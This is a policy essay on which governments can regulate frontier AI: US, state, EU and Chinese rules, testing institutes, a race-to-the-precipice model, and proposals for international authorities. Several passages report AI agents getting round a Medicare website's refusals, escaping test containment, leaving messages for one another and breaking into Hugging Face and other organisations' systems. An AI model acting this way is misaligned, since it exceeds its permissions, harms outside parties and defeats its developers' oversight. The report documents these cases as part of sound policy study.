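| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500m | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation |
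| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Anyone placing such a model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
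| China's generative AI rules, since August 2023 | Anyone offering such services to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment, register, and keep to content rules | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

### Washington's voluntary framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified and concerns only hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials can help choose the partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. PPC Land (2026) notes that it resembles a mandatory scheme from the Biden years that Trump's administration revoked on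 20 January 2025.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, limited it to a few partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that officials had approved a broad release. Conner thinks that after what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached the same conclusion on 26 June.

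The sequence shows that the American government can delay a release without a statute. But this system lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing system has. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Just Security had expected courts to block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a legal basis. That is probably right if a company sues, but OpenAI complied, so there was no case for a court to rule on.

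The secrecy also weakens the argument that voters can hold a government to account. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public would have no obvious way to find out if it did.

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Before the accord, three of the signatories had disclosed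 that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that dropped its auditor would not be fined, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws that create duties come from the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must update their published safety framework every year, send risk assessments to the state and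 protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and let someone outside the company check whether it follows what it has published.

California, where many of the leading developers' staff live, can regulate those developers without help from Washington. But the penalties under its law, SB 53, are tiny, since a $1 million fine is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, which is roughly what Anthropic is now worth. Another weakness, shown in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, is that developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. The commentator Zvi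 Mowshowitz believes something like this has already happened. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy as the real one. Even so, employees and journalists can check a company's conduct against its published promises, and whistleblowers have more protection than before.

### What Congress might add

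Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. It contains five rules:

1. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
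4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
5. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

The first and fourth rules would cover what happens before the public sees a model. Only a host state could easily enforce them, because a foreign regulator may not know that the model exists. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to pass stricter rules, and wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the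 rules.

Critics doubt both the plan and its author. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI says the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one would give companies an official endorsement but do little for safety. This is a serious objection to the testing rules but a weaker one to a waiting period, which gives people time to find problems the tests missed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

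Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likes the essay but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In the autumn the company had circulated a draft bill that differs sharply from Amodei's outline. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should do that only if the federal rules were at least as strict, The Decoder reported.

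Anthropic has an interest in a high bar for emergency orders, having already lost two models to one it considered unjustified. Bullock concedes that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could use against a disliked company. Zvi quotes this view in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* but finds the draft unacceptable, partly because the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, gives regulators much more power to write rules and shut models down. Any power strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also be used to punish a political enemy, and prompt court review is probably the best protection against that misuse.

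The president can veto any bill. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. They need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate, and that looks achievable. They need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, might get that many votes.

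### The EU's law above its member states

The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample to the claim that only a state can bind a company. The EU's 27 member states gave the European Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, require access to a model to run its own tests, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer that refuses. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

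Every developer covered by the Act must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the largest models must also try to make their models misbehave in tests, reduce any "systemic" risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later. It left the duties of general-purpose model developers largely in place.

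LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, and not for the models inside them. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a model that broke out of an internal test, although this is among the events regulators would most want to know about.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so its enforcement record is very short. The clearest case so far came in April, before that power began. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commission relied on existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray. But Anthropic had already chosen to release the model in stages, so the case is weak evidence of what the Commission could make an unwilling developer do.

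### China's registration and content rules

China's main rules for generative AI date from August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it to the public. The service's answers must reflect "core socialist values". The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The James Madison Institute describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

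This gives officials more control over public chatbots than any Western regulator has, but the 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The rules were designed mainly to control information, and a model could answer every political question acceptably and still be useful to a hacker. China has since added AI governance duties to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

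Chinese rules also affect people abroad. A developer in Hangzhou that trains a model to pass the assessment may publish the same weights worldwide, and a user in Jakarta then gets answers shaped by Chinese censors.

### Being the host and controlling the market

A host state can regulate everything a developer does, including training, internal use and sales abroad. A state that controls a large market can only threaten to keep the developer out of it, so the developer weighs its profit there against the cost of complying. If it makes $5 billion a year in Europe and complying costs $1 billion, it will stay. A country where it makes $50 million a year can't impose the same rules on its own, because the developer would leave.

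This kind of leverage also requires that the developer have something to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese government can't threaten to exclude them, however large its market is. A developer that gives its weights away earns little directly from users and may care less about any particular market, though it will usually have other products there.

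The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that EU rules often spread beyond Europe because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" and says it depends on five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules strict. The rules must also target something that can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for each market. The last condition is the doubtful one for AI, because developers can often meet European rules with a separate version.

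Italy provided an early test in 2023, using the EU's data protection law. On 31 March its data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. On 25 April OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Three days later it restored ChatGPT in Italy, with an age check for new Italian users and a form through which Europeans could object to the use of their personal data. OpenAI may have planned the worldwide setting anyway, though the timing suggests that Italy at least sped it up.

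The example suggests that rules about how a service treats its users will often stay local, because software can easily check where a user is. Rules about training and testing are more likely to spread. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested it for Brazil, and if it retrains the model to remove a danger, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere. But it can also release the model in Europe late or not at all, and European rules would then have no effect on what the rest of the world uses.

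### Testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testing bodies, although Britain is neither the main host of frontier developers nor a very large market. Developers let the institute examine models before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it had also given the institute prototypes of safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed. This access helps testers work out whether a model is harmless or merely refuses certain requests, which is hard to judge from the finished product.

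The institute can't compel any of this. At a British summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that several had not yet given the institute the pre-release access it wanted. Britain is only now considering a law to make developers report serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, an advantage most middle powers lack, and Parliament could require the company to open its British offices and records to inspectors. Google might respond by moving sensitive work to California, so the threat of inspection would be more useful for obtaining information than for stopping a model.

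American testing also depends partly on companies agreeing to it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that the Commerce Department has an agreement with Anthropic for pre-release testing, and kept it after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The difference is that Washington can back its requests with export controls. Germany has also founded an AI Security Institute, although LawAI describes its beginnings as "virtual" and its role as unsettled.

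The EU can now compel access to a general-purpose model, but it needs enough skilled people to use that power. Britain has skilled testers but no such power, so a tester who finds a flaw has to rely on the developer to fix it or on another government to insist on a fix. If Conner's worry about the secret American framework proves justified, Britain could also lose its early access, regardless of what developers prefer.

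### States with neither a developer nor a large market

A small state still governs the people and organisations that use AI on its territory. It can require a doctor to approve a chatbot's advice before a patient acts on it, make a bank keep records of automated decisions, and hold either liable in its courts. It can also refuse to buy systems whose developers won't answer questions. A hospital that faces these rules may demand better terms from its supplier, although a supplier with many other customers can refuse.

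Larger countries resorted to the same powers when Mythos appeared. The Bank of England, Britain's Treasury and its financial regulator issued a joint statement. Japan convened a task force for its financial sector, and South Korea set up a security committee, techieray reports. Governments can prepare banks for a dangerous model this way without authority over its developer. A country with few specialists will find even this hard, but it can borrow tests and guidance from a better-equipped regulator.

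None of these powers applies to the decision to train the model. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led it, and the signatories included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House describes it as just a call to action, and it places no obligation on any developer.

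## Which risks of advanced AI are beyond the reach of a single state?

Most of the governments behind that joint statement face risks from models trained by companies in other countries. Economists have long studied a similar problem within countries, in which one town saves money on sewage treatment and pollutes the next town's river.

### Which level should govern what

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates asked when local governments, rather than the central government, should provide a public service. He compared local governments that each choose their own level of the service with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. According to the decentralisation theorem, local choice is at least as efficient if the service affects only local residents and the central government can't provide it more cheaply. If people in different places also want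 different amounts, local choice is more efficient. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) notes that this gain depends on people with similar wishes living near each other.

Rules about chatbots in schools meet all these conditions fairly well. One country can ban the chatbots while its neighbour allows them, and each mostly lives with the results of its own choice. Training frontier models fails the first condition, because a model that helps someone make a virus endangers people everywhere. It also fails the second, because testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether one country or a hundred use the results. Countries' preferences still differ, since a poor country may accept more risk than a rich one in return for faster growth.

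When the decentralisation theorem's conditions fail, it no longer favours local choice, but a central authority would not necessarily do better. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, showed that larger spillovers can strengthen the case for decentralisation. This happens where local governments spend more on a service than the central government would, because each then benefits from its neighbours' higher spending. Similarly, if a world body could agree only on weak rules for AI, everyone might be safer with a few strict national regulators whose precautions also protect people abroad.

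Under the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, a higher level of government should act only when it can show that lower levels can't achieve the aim well enough themselves.

### A precaution the host state won't take

Suppose a precaution, such as several months of extra testing, would cost the host state $10 billion and prevent $50 billion of expected harm worldwide, only $5 billion of it to the host. The host would lose $5 billion overall by taking the precaution, so it declines, although the world would have gained $40 billion.

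A selfish host would take this precaution if it bore more than 20% of the harm, which is the precaution's cost divided by the total harm it prevents. If the harm fell on countries in proportion to their output, the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, would save $12.5 billion and would take the precaution for its own benefit alone. Britain, with about 3% of world output, would not. But even a selfish United States would reject any precaution that cost more than a quarter of the harm it prevented.

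These numbers understate the problem in two ways. Part of the host's $10 billion may be business that its developers lose to foreign rivals, which is a cost to the host but not to the world. The developer also bears much less of the harm than its country does, unless the victims can sue. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces growing legal risks over the incidents described below, so the courts may shift some of the cost back to the developer.

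Other countries could also pay the host to take the precaution. Any payment between $5 billion and $45 billion would leave both sides better off. But each country would prefer the others to pay, and if the host profits from the danger it poses, it has less reason to reduce it.

### Models that broke out of tests

In 2026 an American company's tests affected the Australian government. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was looking up Australian public spending on medicines when a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. The agent found a way round the block and reached internal file names and aggregate health statistics but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called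 the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August and told Australia on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. By then the company was searching about 50 petabytes of logs for similar cases, using nearly 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, though it said a notice didn't necessarily mean a system had been compromised. Australia couldn't have done this search itself, because OpenAI held the logs.

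The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack and had tried to keep them off the internet. The tests included some tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents working on these tasks got online, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

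Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three traced them to misconfigured test environments and had been working with the same outside testing firm, Irregular. One contractor's mistakes could therefore expose outsiders to break-ins by several companies' models.

The United States could have dealt with this danger on its own. The developers are American, so Washington could require them to isolate their tests properly and report break-ins within days. It also has a selfish reason to do so, since the agents reportedly also affected the US departments of Commerce and Education (MeriTalk, *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). Australia could only make its own systems harder to enter. Its government services minister has asked for the data on the old Medicare site to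 be moved to a better-protected one.

The next such accident might be much larger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (Zee News, *It can take over the internet*). This is one executive's forecast, but if the damage came to $400 billion and a quarter of it fell on the United States, spending $10 billion to prevent it would be in the country's own interest at any risk above 10%. Selfishness therefore explains the neglect of moderate harms better than the neglect of catastrophes. A host state that ignores a catastrophic risk probably doubts the forecast or fears a rival.

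### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such rivalry, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

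A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win taken from a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

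s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety is low when there are many teams, when they are hostile, or when capability counts for little compared with taking risks.

The table applies the formulas to teams with the highest enmity the model allows (e = 1) and μ = 2. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure μ or e for real developers.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
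|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and with more information. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, whereas one that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Both results have exceptions. For example, if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. If e fell to 0.5, the risk with two fully informed teams would drop from 42% to 23%.

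The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability, so it does not count against international inspections that check only precautions. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions, without revealing how good its models were, could help teams agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium.

The model assumes one race with one winner. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. In a newer model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, provided the winner gains enough from being first. Holding back does little to protect a player if a rival's failure would ruin that player too.

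*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers to the country that races, and that racing provokes opponents to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is largely about how bad it would be to come second. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster will take far bigger risks than one that expects to live tolerably well with a foreign company's AI.

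### Do sovereign programmes add racers?

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. If that lead is Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. A new team therefore changes nothing unless it takes first or second place.

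Almost all the national programmes described earlier are too far behind to do that, and the Swiss, Singaporean and Indian teams aren't trying to win. An expensive joint project like Leicht's could become a competitor if it succeeded. A secret military programme might also count as one, because those in the lead would have to guess how close it was.

By the same reasoning, the most dangerous rivalry may be the one inside the United States, since the leading American developers are closer to one another than to China's. Washington could make every American developer take the same precautions, so that none of them lost ground to another. If these precautions slowed the companies by more than China's lag of about 6.5 months, Chinese developers might take the lead, though they would probably need longer than that because they would soon have no newer American models to distil. The United States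 could therefore slow its developers for several months without other countries' agreement, but perhaps not for several years.

### Developers ask to slow down together

Frontier developers began asking for coordination in 2026. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, warning that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who quotes the letter, counted 1,324 signatures within a week (Willison, 2026).

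On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly when safeguards can't keep up. He saw little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents, but now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

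Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees' letter acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The race model predicts roughly this, but the belief is also convenient for companies. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, so companies can slow down alone for a short time, though doing so for a year would be much harder.

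The leaders also stand to gain, since a slowdown that binds everyone would protect their position. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that it was unclear how far they would go, or whether competition law would let them coordinate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress were cautious about the employees' letter. They accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but find other parts of the case less clear.

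### How many states have to act?

The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three kinds of global public goods, which benefit people in every country whether or not they helped to pay. Some need one best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for the whole world. Others depend on the weakest link, such as eradicating smallpox, which required every country to succeed because the virus could have spread again from the last one. The third kind depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, such as slowing climate change, where each country's emissions cuts help a little.

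Progress in safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop agents from breaking out of tests and publishes it, every developer can use it. A single rich state could pay for the work and would probably gain enough to justify the cost, though it may wait in the hope that another state pays first. But the discovery helps only where developers adopt it, and if adopting it takes time or money, each state that hosts developers may have to require it by law.

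A single state can't prevent the misuse of stolen or published model weights, because thieves need only one badly guarded copy, and once a developer anywhere publishes a dangerous model, strict rules elsewhere can't recall it. OpenAI expects open models to soon match its own in hacking ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, the security engineer Matt Suiche said such attacks were already possible without the latest models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

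But published weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the break-in (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*, 2026). A state can also reduce the damage from other countries' carelessness by fixing its own software. Protecting a population from a new virus is much harder than fixing software, so the argument for international control of weights is stronger for biology than for hacking.

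How much each developer's restraint helps depends on the type of risk. If each test of a powerful agent carries some risk of an accident, every company that runs fewer tests makes the world a little safer. But if the main danger is the first AI that people can't control, one determined developer can undo much of the others' restraint by building it. Restraint then needs full participation, as smallpox eradication did, but only from the few developers near the frontier.

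### Local, cross-border and global harms

This gives a rough way to sort AI's harms by who suffers them and who could prevent them.

| Reach | Example | What one state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A hospital's chatbot gives patients bad advice | Nearly everything, by regulating the hospital |
| Cross-border | A model under test in California breaks into a website in Canberra | The host state can prevent it; the victim can only strengthen its own defences |
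| Global | A published model helps someone make a pandemic virus, or a race ends with an AI that nobody can control | Only part of what would prevent it, since other states host developers or copies of the model |

One model can cause all three kinds of harm, so a government can't give the whole model to one level of authority.

A single state can prevent cross-border harms if it hosts the developer responsible. Australia, for example, depends on the United States to protect Australian websites, whether deliberately or as a side effect of rules written for other purposes. But no host state can prevent global harms alone, even if it gives everyone's interests equal weight. American laws don't bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and if one developer held back for years, another might just build the dangerous model instead.

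### Could two host states handle the global risks?

Almost all developers near the frontier are American or Chinese, and most of the world's AI computing power is in those two countries. If the United States and China agreed on precautions, they might not need other countries to join. Two governments can bargain more easily than 190, and these two have already begun talks on AI.

In the spillover example, two hosts acting together would also do better than one. They produce a little over two-fifths of the world's output, so they would bear about $21 billion of the $50 billion harm if it fell in proportion to output. That is more than the $10 billion the precaution costs, so they would accept it even if they cared only about themselves. For the next few years they could probably also hold back third countries, since nobody else can supply enough comparable chips.

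A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads Anthropic's June proposal as requiring both countries to take part. Their participation is surely necessary for a long pause, and it might be enough to slow the training of the most advanced models, but it would do much less about model weights that anyone can already download. As computing gets cheaper, developers in more countries will be able to build what only the leaders can build today, so an agreement between two governments would have to include others or rely on tighter chip controls.

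The two might also ignore harms that fall mainly on people elsewhere, who would have no vote on their decisions. They would still reject a precaution that cost more than two-fifths of the harm it prevented, and they could agree on rules that protected their companies' lead as well as the public.

Many of the countries in that position signed the joint declaration of 21 September, but the United States and China did not. Australia signed 11 days after OpenAI told it about the Medicare break-in. The signatories asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards and bring states together when AI systems passed certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A bargain between Washington and Beijing could make these countries safer, but they would have to accept whatever precautions the two governments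 chose.

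## What could an international authority over frontier AI do?

The joint declaration of 21 September 2026 is the closest governments have come to proposing a world authority for AI. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted testing. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", which means checking that the parties keep an agreement rather than taking their word for it.

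Leaders signed for the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list dates from 21 September and remains open to others. It does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. France launched a similar text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands also signed it, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

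The September declaration isn't binding either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency or testing regime and doesn't define the capability thresholds at which the institution would bring states together. The declaration also doesn't settle who would vote, who would pay, or whether inspectors could enter a data centre in a country that objected. As the declaration is worded, the institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but not stop anyone from training it. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked G7 leaders for something similarly modest, an "international forum" to agree on testing standards, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Researchers have designed much stronger bodies than either of these.

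### Certifying countries' regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its main model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency can't ground aircraft, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short, and China and the EU have similar policies.

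An AI authority would certify a country if its laws met the minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. One possible standard would require each country to license data centres with more than 1,000 such chips and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training Switzerland's largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so even a university project could need a licence.

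Many agreements are poorly enforced because punishing a violator is costly and each member hopes another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Punishment would then be automatic unless members agreed to stop it. But if one large market left, others might follow.

National regulators would still deal with the developers, so an American company wouldn't have to open its files to foreign officials. Small states could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them. But the plan leaves out military AI, so a government could avoid oversight by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

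### Inspectors and a chip treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models its proposals on nuclear governance. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor large training runs and eventually inspect data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let only countries that met the agency's standards import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Countries that already had large stocks would still have a reason to comply, because they would want the next generation of chips.

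Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to actively support the chip treaty. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield expects China to be left out of the treaty because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Its absence would be a serious gap because the developers closest to the American frontier are Chinese. Belfield replies that controls already keep the best chips from China, and the treaty would at least offer a way to relax them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might also resent having to qualify for chips they can now negotiate for directly.

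### A monopoly on the most advanced AI

Both designs leave frontier development with companies and states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider giving that work to a single international body and denying everyone else the means to do it. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody outside the body had enough chips for a frontier training run, rather than judge whether a particular run was acceptable.

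The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists wrote in 1946. They concluded that inspection alone could never provide security against nuclear weapons, partly because countries would keep arguing over which uses were peaceful. They therefore wanted an international authority to control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The equivalent for AI would be controlling the supply of advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it's too early to choose between a monopoly, inspections, and keeping the technology from spreading.

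### A treaty to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) instead proposes a treaty that would stop everyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that such AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

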